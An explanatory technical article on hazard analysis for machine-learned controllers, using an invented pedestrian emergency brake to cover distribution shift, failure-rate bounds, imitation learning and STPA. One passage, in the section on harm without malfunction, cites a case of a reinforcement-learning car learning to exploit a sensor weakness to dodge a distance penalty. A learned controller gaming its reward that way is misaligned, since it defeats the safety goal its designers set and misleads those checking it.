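# Hazard analysis for machine-learned components whose safety depends on deployment conditions

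## Why a learned controller can be safe in one place and dangerous in another

In safety engineering, hazard analysis is the search for the states in which a system can do harm, and the ways it could enter them, before anyone gets hurt. Its classic methods were developed for machines whose parts had written specifications. Many newer machines contain a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from fitting a mathematical function to data or experience rather than from instructions written by programmers. A *learned controller* is a learned component whose output acts on a physical process, directly or through other parts. One example is the program that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake. A learned controller can work well in the conditions in which its makers trained and tested it and badly in others, even if nothing inside it breaks.

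Pedestrian emergency braking in cars already on sale works much better in some conditions than in others. It cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, according to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. But Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, cite earlier work that found the benefit by day and none at night. Reflective clothing, which helps drivers see pedestrians, may hide them from some of these systems. AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, a news report on tests by the motoring club AAA, says that the avoidance rate at night rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. In the same report, the effect of high-visibility clothing at night ranges from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. These figures describe whole cars, so they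 don't show how much is due to a learned detector and how much to headlights or brakes. Still, a single success rate for emergency braking means little without the conditions in which it was measured.

### How training produces a controller

*Supervised learning* starts from examples with the right answers attached. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, describe it as a search through a family of functions. The designers collect pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an input such as a camera image and $y_i$ the right answer, such as "person, here". They choose a family of functions $h_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$ that a program can adjust, and a penalty $\ell$ for wrong answers. (Machine-learning texts call the penalty a loss, a word with another meaning in safety engineering.) The program then looks for parameters that make the average penalty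 small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Every example has the same weight in this sum. Suppose 1% of the examples show fog. A change to $\theta$ that raises the error rate in fog by ten percentage points, and lowers it elsewhere by only 0.2 points, still lowers the average error rate, because 0.99 × 0.2 is more than 0.01 × 10. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes this as a general pattern in which learning methods favour common cases and make more mistakes in uncommon ones. Designers can give dangerous cases extra weight if they know which cases those are.

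In *reinforcement learning*, a controller learns from rewards instead of a list of right answers. It acts, often in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in the long run. Its training data therefore depend on what it tried. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that reinforcement learning typically explores only a subset of the possible behaviours, so it has the same weakness as training on an incomplete set of examples. The National Academies credit the method with highly effective controllers for complex machines, but warn that those controllers may become unstable and cause crashes.

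A learned component usually sits in a chain of conventional ones. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When radar detects an object ahead, conventional code calculates how many seconds remain before a collision. If fewer than four remain, the code passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which classifies the object as a person or not. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and hand-written rules reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power. The training and test data came from 4,928 simulated scenes with a pedestrian and 100 with plain shapes such as cones.

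### What a test result covers

Before release, engineers run the finished function on examples that played no part in its training. Call the probability distribution behind those examples $P$. The test estimates

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x), y)\big],$$

the average penalty when situations arrive as they do under $P$. In service they arrive under some other distribution $Q$, and the figure that matters there is $R_Q(h)$. The function $h$ is the same in both. What differs is how often its weak spots come up, and a test sample from $P$ contains few examples, or none, of whatever is rare under $P$.

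Engineers rely on the assumption that an input between two training examples will get an answer between theirs, which the National Academies call an assumption of smoothness. Some algorithms do not always satisfy even this assumption. A learned function may also rely on the wrong feature of its training data. One program for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background. It would have scored well on test photographs that also showed bears in snow, but it would have mistaken a dog in snow for a bear.

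By the same reasoning, SMIRK's test results hold for the conditions its makers simulated: clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, a rural single-lane road, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues chose this narrow set so they could finish a complete safety argument for it.

### Losses, hazards and the conditions around them

A *loss* is an outcome that those responsible want to prevent, such as death, injury or damage. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, defines a *hazard* as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its surroundings. In its example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material, and the loss is deaths downwind. Engineers can prevent the release, but they cannot control the wind or move the nearest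 city. With an emergency brake, the loss is an injured pedestrian, and the hazard is a car that approaches a pedestrian without slowing in time, even if the pedestrian jumps clear.

A hazard in this sense belongs to the whole system. Borg and colleagues list two for SMIRK, a missed pedestrian and braking for a "ghost". Leveson and Thomas would probably classify the missed pedestrian as a cause rather than a hazard, since it is harmless if the driver brakes in time. The SMIRK team recognised this when it rated a missed pedestrian highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. It rated ghost braking hardly controllable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

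The *operating domain* is the stated set of conditions in which a system should work, known in the standards as the operational design domain (ODD). A *safety assumption* is a statement about the surroundings, the sensors or the dynamics on which a claim of safety rests. The two partly overlap. "The car travels at 70 km/h or less" can be both, but "Fog is rare" is an assumption that a list of permitted conditions would normally leave out. If fog turns out to be common, the safety claim can fail even though the car never leaves its operating domain.

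### Three ways for service to differ from training

*Distribution shift* means that some situations, or the right answers in them, are more or less likely in deployment than they were in training. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as any change in the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and answers $y$. That distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and researchers usually classify shifts by which factor changes.

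In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes but the correct output for each input stays the same. For example, when a driver moves from a dry inland town to a foggy coast, foggy images become more common, but a person in fog is still a person. This shift would not affect a perfect detector, but *Shift Happens* notes that it can make a suboptimal classifier less accurate, because the new inputs may be the ones it gets wrong.

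*Label shift*, or prior probability shift, is a change in how often each outcome occurs, $p(y)$, while the appearance of each outcome stays the same. When a school lets out, many more of the shapes near the kerb are children about to step into the road. A detector that learned on empty country roads to ignore ambiguous shapes will then be wrong more often.

Under *concept shift*, the right answer to the same input changes, so $p(y \mid x)$ changes. Suppose an emergency braking controller takes an image and the car's speed as input and answers "brake now" or "wait". The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* prescribes a test track with a friction coefficient of 1.02. On that surface, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about $v^2/2\mu g \approx 9.6$ metres to stop, ignoring any delay before the brakes take effect. Poor tyres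 that halve the friction double the distance to about 19 metres. If a person is 15 metres ahead, "wait" is therefore right at the test track's friction but wrong at half that friction, even though the image and speed are the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type of shift for any learning method, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between input and answer.

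In practice, changed inputs and changed answers are harder to separate. A foggy coast, for example, may also have more people on foot. Comparing answers to the same input also requires that input to occur in both places, and camera images never match exactly. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) instead pairs training inputs with deployment inputs through optimal transport, which matches two distributions at the least total cost, and then compares the answers within each pair. This theory still distinguishes changed inputs from changed answers.

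The National Academies attribute shifts to gaps in the training data, differences between simulation and reality, and rare cases that become common. The last is a familiar problem in hospitals. For example, a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital is used on a different mix of patients when a veterans' hospital installs it.

### Harm without malfunction

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, counts something as a hazard only if it could do harm through the "malfunctioning behaviour" of the system under study. This covers failures such as a burst brake line. In 2017, Salay and colleagues examined how the standard would apply to machine learning. One of their criticisms was that this definition is too narrow, and they recommended a broader one. Their main example was a driver who overestimates the driver-assistance system, stops watching the road, loses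 practice and cannot take over when needed. This can cause harm even though the system has not malfunctioned.

They found less to object to on other points. A car trained by reinforcement learning might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors to avoid the penalty for driving too close to other vehicles. They traced this to a fault in the reward function, which the standard already covers. They also classed a defective training set as a fault and a wrong output as an ordinary failure.

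Salay and colleagues' 2017 analysis supports the argument that distribution shift falls outside the definition, though they do not make that argument themselves. A malfunction is a departure from a specified function, and they raise the possibility that nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. The training set serves as the specification, and it is always incomplete. Engineers then set a tolerated error rate. SMIRK's requirements, for example, allow the detector a miss rate of up to 7% for pedestrians within 50 metres, and it is unclear which of those misses would count as malfunctions. A detector may miss someone in fog, and the car may hit them, even though the hardware is sound, the parameters are the ones training produced, and the error rate on the test data is within its limit.

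Safety standards have since expanded to cover this problem. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes a companion to ISO 26262, then in preparation, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF, ISO 21448). It covers harm that arises from the limits of sensors and algorithms when nothing has malfunctioned. Borg and colleagues note that a system can satisfy ISO 26262 and still be hazardous because it perceives its surroundings too poorly.

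The problem predates learned components. Leveson and Thomas recount the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected such signals, but the software requirements did not include them. The software registered a landing and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface, although no component had failed. If a hazard is a state of the whole system, regardless of its cause, analysts can ask how to prevent the crash without first settling whether the software malfunctioned.

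### A brake that meets more fog

Suppose a car has a forward camera, a learned pedestrian detector and an emergency brake. An *encounter* is any case where a person is in the car's path and the brake should act. In the training and test data, 1% of encounters took place in fog, but the maker then sells the car in a region where 20% do. If the detector misses people more often in fog, which training on so few foggy encounters would do little to prevent, its overall failure rate will be higher in that region. The size of the increase depends on its failure rates in fog and in clear air.

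*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this pattern *sub-population shift*. The data are a mixture of groups, $\sum_k \alpha_k\, p_k(x,y)$, and in deployment the shares $\alpha_k$ become $\beta_k$ while each group's distribution $p_k$ stays the same. Here the shares of clear air and fog change from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.80, 0.20). Because fog is visible in the image, the right answer for each image stays the same, so the change is also a covariate shift.

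An honest safety claim for this brake has to be conditional. The federal test conditions are a good model for the conditions to write down. The standard, which applies to most new light vehicles from September 2029, rules out testing in precipitation or when fog affects visibility. It calls for a dry road, unobstructed sensors, the original tyres and a load of at most 277 kg. Light must be at least 2,000 lux or at most 0.2 lux, so dusk falls in the gap. A car that passes has demonstrated nothing outside those limits. For the invented car the claim might read: the brake is safe, in the sense that it fails in no more than an agreed share of encounters, if

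1. fog accompanies no more than about 1% of encounters and is no thicker than in the test data;
2. the light stays within the range of the tests, without a low sun straight ahead;
3. the camera and the windscreen in front of it are clean, and the camera sits where it sat during data collection;
4. people in the road look and move like those in the data, including their clothing and posture;
5. tyres, road surface and load allow the deceleration for which the designers set the braking threshold;
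6. the driver keeps watching the road and does not treat the brake as a substitute for attention.

On the foggy coast the first condition is false, so the test results no longer support the claim. This doesn't prove that the brake is dangerous, but the way training weights rare cases gives a reason to expect it to perform worse there. The reflective clothing example shows why the fourth condition matters. The fifth condition concerns concept shift, since worn tyres change what the car should do without changing what the camera records.

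Several kinds of evidence bear on a claim of this form. Statistical theory can put an upper bound on how much the failure rate could rise when the share of fog changes by a known amount. Experts who work back from the hazard to its causes may find a seventh condition that belongs on the list, and an audit can compare the written operating domain with what the data contain. Simulation can supply the fog that the test drives lacked, to the extent that simulated fog resembles real fog. A mathematical proof can cover every situation that satisfies its stated assumptions, but no others. Once the car is on the road, a monitor can estimate whether the assumptions still hold, and a crash investigation can reveal an assumption that nobody had written down. Some of this evidence has to wait until then. The National Academies conclude that detectors of unfamiliar inputs and of departures from the operating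 domain themselves rest on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment.

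## What statistical theory allows one to carry over from testing to service

### A clean test under matching conditions

Suppose for a moment that the maker sells the invented brake only where fog is as rare as it was in the test data. The engineers put the finished brake through $n$ encounters from that mix, and it never fails. If its true failure rate per encounter is $p$, and encounters are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean test is $(1-p)^n$. The engineers then look for the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

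$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no failures occur in $n$ trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, a result called the *rule of three*. After 10,000 encounters without a failure, the bound is 0.03%. A brake with a higher failure rate would complete that test without failure less than one time in twenty. The 95% describes the reliability of the procedure, not the probability that this particular brake meets the bound. Failures during the test raise the bound, to about $4.7/n$ after one and $7.8/n$ after three.

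The trials must be independent, so each trial must be an encounter, not a camera frame. A hundred consecutive images of one pedestrian are much closer to one trial than to a hundred. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) makes the same assumption about successive inputs to a classifier. The controller must also stay the same, so a maker who retrains the network after the test has to start the count of trials again. Finally, the test encounters must come from the mix that the car will meet in service, which is the requirement that fails on the foggy coast.

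### The same brake in more fog

Assume that the brake fails in 0.01% of encounters in clear air and in 2% of encounters in fog.

| | Failure rate | Share of encounters in training and tests | Share on the foggy coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.01% | 99% | 80% |
| Fog | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| **Average failure rate** | | **0.03%** | **0.41%** |

The brake's average failure rate is 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.03% in the training mix and 0.80 × 0.01% + 0.20 × 2% ≈ 0.41% on the coast. The brake therefore fails about 14 times as often on the coast, even though the controller is unchanged. Fog causes two-thirds of the failures in the training mix, but so few failures occur there that nobody is likely to notice this.

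A test of 10,000 encounters from the training mix contains about 100 in fog. A brake that fails in 2% of foggy encounters has about a 13% chance of getting through all 100 without a failure, since $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$. Even with no failures, the rule of three only bounds the fog failure rate at about 3%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% requires 3,000 foggy encounters without a failure, and collecting that many from the training mix takes about 300,000 encounters. Testing deliberately in fog takes far fewer, but engineers can only do that if they have identified fog as a relevant condition.

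### Two bounds for a changed mix

Engineers often know how the mix of conditions will change without knowing the failure rate in each condition. They can still bound the failure rate in service. Let condition $i$ have share $p_i$ in the tests and $q_i$ in service, and let $r_i$ be the failure rate in it, the same in both places. The overall rates are then $R_P = \sum_i p_i r_i$ and $R_Q = \sum_i q_i r_i$, and their difference is

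$$R_Q - R_P = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\, r_i \;\le\; \sum_{i:\,q_i > p_i} (q_i - p_i) = d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

The inequality holds because every $r_i$ lies between 0 and 1, so a condition that becomes more common can add at most its increase in share to the failure rate, and a condition that becomes rarer can add nothing. The sum on the right is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. For the brake it is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, so the failure rate on the coast is at most 0.03% + 19%. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful. It allows for a brake that fails in every additional foggy encounter, which the tests have already ruled out. With 1% fog and an average failure rate of 0.03% in the tests, the failure rate in fog cannot exceed 3%.

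A second bound uses that information. Multiplying and dividing each term by $p_i$ gives

$$R_Q = \sum_i p_i\,\frac{q_i}{p_i}\, r_i \;\le\; \left(\max_i \frac{q_i}{p_i}\right) R_P$$

Fog has the largest ratio of coastal to test frequency, 0.20/0.01 = 20, so the failure rate on the coast is at most 20 × 0.03% = 0.6%. The true rate is 0.41%. Tightening the bound would require more information about the brake, because a brake that fails in 3% of foggy encounters and never in clear air would have the same average failure rate in the tests and would reach 0.6% on the coast. If the failure rate is unknown but 10,000 test encounters produced no failures, the rule of three gives 0.03% as its 95% upper confidence limit, and the bound for the coast is again 0.6%.

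The published theorems are more general than these two lines of algebra. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) gives Ben-David and colleagues' form of the additive bound, which has an extra term for how often the right answer differs between training and service. That term covers concept shift. If worn tyres change the right answer from "wait" to "brake now" in 5% of encounters, the bound rises by another five percentage points. *Distributionally Robust Domain Adaptation* (2022) gives the multiplicative form, in which a constant $B$ multiplies the measured training error. Further terms shrink as the samples from training and service grow, but they increase with $B$, so a larger shift also requires more data.

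### Conditions that training never contained

Suppose that sleet accompanies 1% of encounters on the coast and none in the training data. The ratio for sleet is then 0.01/0, and the multiplicative bound becomes infinite. More testing on the training mix would not help, because those tests contain no sleet either. The standard problem of a biased sample includes such gaps. Mohri's lecture slides, *Advanced Machine Learning*, define that problem by two conditions: every situation in training can also occur in service, though not necessarily the reverse, and the right answers are the same in both. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a refined multiplicative bound that allows for conditions about which the training data are uninformative. But this bound assumes that the error under those conditions is small, and the engineers want to find out whether that is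 true for sleet.

The additive bound is more useful here because sleet in 1% of encounters can add at most one percentage point to the failure rate, even if the brake fails in sleet every time. The engineers can use the ratio for tested conditions and add the full share of encounters in untested ones, for a total of about 1.6%. To do this, they need an estimate of how common the untested conditions are. They can get one for sleet from a weather service, but they can't look up the frequency of a condition nobody has identified.

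Both calculations also depend on how narrowly the engineers define each condition. Narrower definitions make the claim reflect more accurately what was tested, but they raise the bound. The factor of 20 assumes that fog on the coast is like fog in the tests, only more frequent. If a quarter of the coastal fog is thicker than any in the test data, thick fog is an untested condition with a 5% share, and the bound rises from 0.6% to more than 5%.

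Engineers also cannot avoid the choice by comparing raw images. Two finite sets of photographs have no image in common, so a direct count would put their total variation distance at 1, the maximum, even if both came from the same road on the same day. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) says that this distance tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from finite samples. Researchers have therefore proposed many weaker distances, which count only the differences that matter to the family of functions in use. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates 24 groups of such results. Eighteen add a term to the training error and three multiply it. Sixteen contain a quantity that nobody can estimate from the available data. In one common bound, this quantity is the error that the best single function would make in training and service together.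 Estimating it requires correct labels from service, which a maker does not have if its cars send back unlabelled images from the coast. The survey lists several impossibility results for that situation, even under covariate shift.

### When the controller causes the shift

Like the weather, a controller's own actions can change the mix of situations it meets. The emergency brake acts once and the encounter is over, but a steering controller gives several commands a second, and each command affects what the camera sees next. In *imitation learning*, designers train such a controller to copy the actions of an expert, such as a human driver, in recorded situations. The recordings show only the situations that the expert gets into. A small error can take the car to the edge of the lane, where the expert never drove, so the controller has no example to follow there.

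Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the controller departs from the expert's action in situations from the expert's own driving, and let the task last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

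Here $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the learned controller and $\pi^*$ the expert. The square arises because the controller fails to recover from an error, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and a controller that never recovers incurs a cost on all $T-t+1$ remaining steps. For small $\varepsilon$, the expected total is about $\varepsilon T^2/2$.

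A controller that steers five times a second takes 300 steps in a one-minute drive. If its error rate $\varepsilon$ is 0.01% and each error affects only one step, it spends an average of 0.03 steps off course. If it never recovers from its first error, the average is about 4.5 steps, 150 times as many. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first average and roughly quadruples the second. A test on recordings of the expert measures only $\varepsilon$, so it can't distinguish a controller that recovers from one that doesn't.

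Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The designers train a first controller on the expert's recordings and let it drive. They record the situations it gets into, ask the expert for the right action in each, add these examples to the data and train again. After several rounds, the training data cover the situations the controller brings about.

One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A controller trained only on a human's demonstration laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds, each adding one lap of data, DAgger produced a controller that no longer fell off. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., a controller trained only on the expert's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program,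 always jumped well before it reached them, so the data had no example of how to get over an obstacle from right beside it.

DAgger's guarantee depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Let $u$ be the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra loss is then about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in situations the learned controller reaches by itself. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews a later proof of the same linear growth under a similar condition. A car that drifts in its lane satisfies this condition. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the extra loss again grows as $T^2$. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the errors that matter most in a hazard analysis. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that without some such condition,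 no algorithm can do better than quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during training.

DAgger also requires letting a partly trained controller drive, which is harmless in a game but elsewhere requires a simulator or a safety driver. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still calls it a standard method. The paper also describes a common alternative, in which the robot carries out several actions for each decision. This leaves fewer decisions in which errors can compound, but the robot reacts later to anything new. Other designers build controllers that stay near their training data and try to prove that they do.

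### Lippi's three errors

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, extends the problem to neural networks inside conventional feedback loops and separates three sources of error. The *identification error* arises before deployment. An unstable machine, such as a walking robot, needs a conventional controller to hold it upright while engineers collect data. That controller reacts to every disturbance, so its commands correlate with the noise, and the network partly learns the noise. The *action error* arises when the finished network starts to act and moves the machine into states the data did not cover. The *tracking error* remains if the network keeps learning in service, because the best parameters change with the states.

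Lippi's test case is a simulated Duffing oscillator, in effect a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches, representing the joint of a wearable robot. During data collection, a conventional controller keeps the motion small, with an amplitude of 0.3. The stiffening term is then at most about 0.004 per step, well below the random disturbance of 0.025, so the network has almost no chance to learn it. Lippi then freezes the network, adds its output to the conventional controller's, and commands a much larger motion.

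The system with the frozen network diverged in 64 of 100 runs. In the 36 stable runs, its mean squared tracking error was 0.12, lower than the 0.20 of the conventional controller alone. A reader who saw only these averages would prefer the frozen network, even though it diverged in most runs. A network that kept learning, with a limit on the size of each adjustment, reduced the error to 0.0044.

Lippi takes the divergence as confirmation of the action error, but the experiment doesn't isolate that error. The larger motion was part of the new task, so the network would have met unfamiliar states even if its own commands had been perfect. A cleaner test would keep the motion the same and change only which controller is acting. Learning in service has another drawback, which the tracking error does not measure. The rule of three assumes an unchanged controller, but a network that adjusts itself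 at every step is no longer the one that passed the test. In Lippi's comparison, a classical adaptive controller with no neural network had an error of 0.0062, close to the best result.

### Weighting each condition by its expected use

Software engineers call the distribution of inputs that a program will meet in use its *operational profile*. Dong and colleagues build a reliability estimate for classifiers on it. They divide the possible inputs into cells, estimate the failure probability $\lambda_i$ in each cell, and weight it by the probability $Op_i$ that the next input falls there:

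$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

The fog calculation is this formula with two cells. The formula is practical because a change of region alters only the weights. After a test with no failures in 9,900 encounters in clear air and 100 in fog, the rule of three gives bounds of 0.03% and 3%. With the weights for the coast, the overall bound is 0.80 × 0.03% + 0.20 × 3% ≈ 0.62%, at a joint confidence of at least 90%. Nearly all of this bound comes from the small number of encounters in fog. With 3,000 failure-free encounters in fog, it would drop to about 0.04%. Engineers can use the formula to see where more testing would lower the bound most.

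Images don't come divided into cells, so Dong and colleagues measure the smallest distance between two examples with different right answers and make their cells smaller than that. Each cell should then have a single right answer. They estimate the cells' weights by smoothing the collected data into a density. They estimate each cell's failure probability by giving the classifier random inputs from that cell and counting the wrong answers. In a worked example with points on a square divided into 62,500 cells, the weighted failure probability was 0.49%, compared with a plain average of 0.30%. The weighted figure is higher because the errors cluster along the border between the two classes, where inputs are also common.

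The error on held-out test data in the same example was 1.8%, nearly four times the weighted estimate. Dong and colleagues take the low figures as a sign of a robust classifier, but the figures could also be low because of how the method handles the many cells that contain no labelled example. In these cells it treats the classifier's own majority vote as the right answer, so a classifier that is consistently wrong throughout a cell is counted as having no errors there. Dong and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs really badly in some regions. Applied to the brake, the method could report no errors in sleet for a detector that misses everyone in sleet.

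The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For a simulated underwater vehicle with a camera, Dong and colleagues compressed each image to eight numbers, estimated the profile in that smaller space and tested only a random sample of cells. They then used the estimate to judge *adversarial training*, which also trains the model on inputs altered to cause errors. It lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated failure probability, but on a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, it cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a loss can make a classifier less reliable overall.

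The calculation requires a profile known in advance. Dong and colleagues estimate it from the collected data, but they concede that makers usually balance training data across categories, so the data do not match expected use. They suggest reweighting the data with expert knowledge or records from similar products, and updating the profile in service. For the brake, that means using data from cars already driving on the coast to learn how much of the driving there happens in fog.

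### From an error rate to a hazard rate

Safety standards for some industries state a *tolerable hazard rate*, the highest acceptable frequency of a hazard. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using error bounds for learned components when calculating a system's hazard rate. If a car's automatic brake is needed once per 1,000 hours of driving and fails to act at most 0.6% of those times, it fails at most six times per million hours. After allowing for drivers who brake in time, analysts can compare this rate with the tolerable one.

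Kaindl and Kramer want to use a *generalisation bound*, which learning theory derives from the training data themselves. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true error} \le \text{error on the training data} + f(H, D, \delta)$$

The last term depends on the family of functions $H$, the data $D$ and the chosen confidence. It compensates for the parameters having been fitted to the same examples. A test on fresh data needs no such term, so the rule of three is much simpler. For deep networks, Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that the bounds still differ from the measured errors "by magnitudes", although the bounds rank networks in roughly the right order. Nearly every useful component would fail an assessment that used a bound 100 times too high.

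Kaindl and Kramer's procedure also undermines its own assumption. If the bound is too high, the engineers add training data, especially rare and borderline cases, and try again. But the bound holds only if training and service follow the same distribution, and deliberately adding a surplus of rare cases changes the training distribution. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge this problem but say only that it will require care. They also say that any such bound can be used only if one knows how an error of the learned component contributes to the hazard, which has to be learned from an analysis of the whole system.

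## Tracing hazards from the whole system down to the training data

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding how a whole system, including any learned component, could cause harm. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a controller (a program, person or organisation) gives a command that is wrong for the situation, or the machine does not carry out the right one. A broken part is only one possible cause. Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps. Analysts state the losses and hazards, draw the system as a set of control loops, list the commands that could be unsafe, and look for why each might occur. The invented emergency brake is simple enough to illustrate all four steps.

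### The brake as a control loop

The maker of the brake might want to prevent two losses:

- L1: death or injury of a person on foot
- L2: death or injury of someone in this car or another vehicle

Two hazards can lead to them:

- H1: the car approaches a person in its path without slowing in time (L1)
- H2: the car brakes hard on a clear road (L2)

Neither hazard mentions the camera or the detector. Leveson and Thomas keep individual components out of hazards so that analysts do not settle on one cause before looking for others. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint, for example that the car must slow in time for any person in its path.

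A control loop consists of a controller, a process, commands from the controller to the process, and feedback from the process to the controller. In the invented car, the controller is the learned detector and the conventional code that determines when to brake. The process is the moving car, the command is "brake", and the feedback is the camera image and the car's speed. According to Leveson and Thomas, every controller contains a *process model*, which is its internal picture of the process and the surroundings, and a *control algorithm*, which is the rule for choosing a command from that picture. The driver is a second controller of the same car, whose process model includes an expectation of what the automatic brake will do.

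Drawing the loop can expose gaps before anyone has considered a fault. Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback that a controller needs from its responsibilities. The brake controller has to stop the car short of a person, so it needs feedback on whether someone is in the path, how far away they are, the car's speed, the tyres' grip on the road and how far the camera can see. The camera and the wheel sensors supply the first three. Nothing in the invented car measures grip or visibility. The designers made assumptions about both in advance, and these are already on the list of conditions for the brake's safety claim, but an analyst could have found them from the drawing without seeing that list.

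### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

An *unsafe control action* is a command that, in a particular context and in worst-case surroundings, leads to a hazard. Withholding a command counts too. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, and for the command "brake" the analysis might begin like this:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The brake controller does not give the command when a person is in the car's path and the car will hit them unless it brakes. | H1 |
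| Given | UCA-2: The controller gives the command when the road ahead is clear and another vehicle follows closely. | H2 |
| Given | UCA-3: The controller commands too little braking force when a person is in the path. | H1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | UCA-4: The controller gives the command after the car has passed the last point from which it could stop short of the person. | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | UCA-5: The controller ends the command while the car is still moving towards the person. | H1 |
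| Stopped too soon or held too long | UCA-6: The controller holds the command after the person has left the road and traffic is approaching from behind. | H2 |

Each entry names the controller, the command, the context and the hazard. The context has to be the true state of the road. Writing "when the detector misses a person" in UCA-1 would be a mistake, because a miss is one possible cause, and the analyst might then overlook other causes, such as a slow processor or a cut wire.

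UCA-1 stays in the table even though an attentive driver could still brake. STPA is a worst-case method, and Leveson and Thomas do not let analysts remove an unsafe action because a safeguard exists. The SMIRK team, by contrast, treated the driver as a safeguard when it rated a missed pedestrian "highly controllable". The STPA rule seems better for an emergency brake, because manufacturers fit these brakes for the times when drivers fail to look, and a rating that relies on the driver's attention ignores those times.

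Engineers also turn each unsafe action into a requirement. For UCA-1, the controller must give the command whenever a person is in the path and the car has to brake to avoid them. Leveson and Thomas prefer absolute requirements like this one because they consider it impossible to ensure that a system with a lot of software meets a numerical one. But no learned detector will meet an absolute requirement every time, so engineers also have to measure how often it fails. They can use STPA to identify the contexts in which to test, and a bound such as the rule of three to calculate how often the controller might still fail there.

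### Why the brake might not act

A *loss scenario* explains how an unsafe action could occur, or why a safe command might have no effect. Leveson and Thomas list four reasons for an unsafe action: the controller itself breaks, its control algorithm is flawed, another controller gives it an unsafe instruction, or its process model is wrong. In their example of a wrong process model, an aircraft's wheels may briefly stop turning during a skid, so the speed signal drops to zero. The automatic brake controller then treats the aircraft as stopped and does not brake, although every part works as specified.

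They warn against listing factors such as "sensor failure" or "loss of power" on their own. Such a list hides how factors combine, and analysts tend to miss combinations of factors that each look harmless.

Practitioners complained that this last step felt ad hoc compared with the neat table of unsafe actions. In response, Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sets out a stricter procedure. For every unsafe action the analysts first write down four broad scenarios, which differ in where the loop goes wrong. For a person in the car's path they would be:

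- **Misread feedback.** The image shows the person, and the controller still does not brake.
- **Inadequate feedback.** The image does not adequately show the person.
- **A faulty command path.** The controller gives the command, but it does not reach the brakes properly.
- **A faulty response.** The command arrives, but the car does not slow as it should, perhaps because the road is wet.

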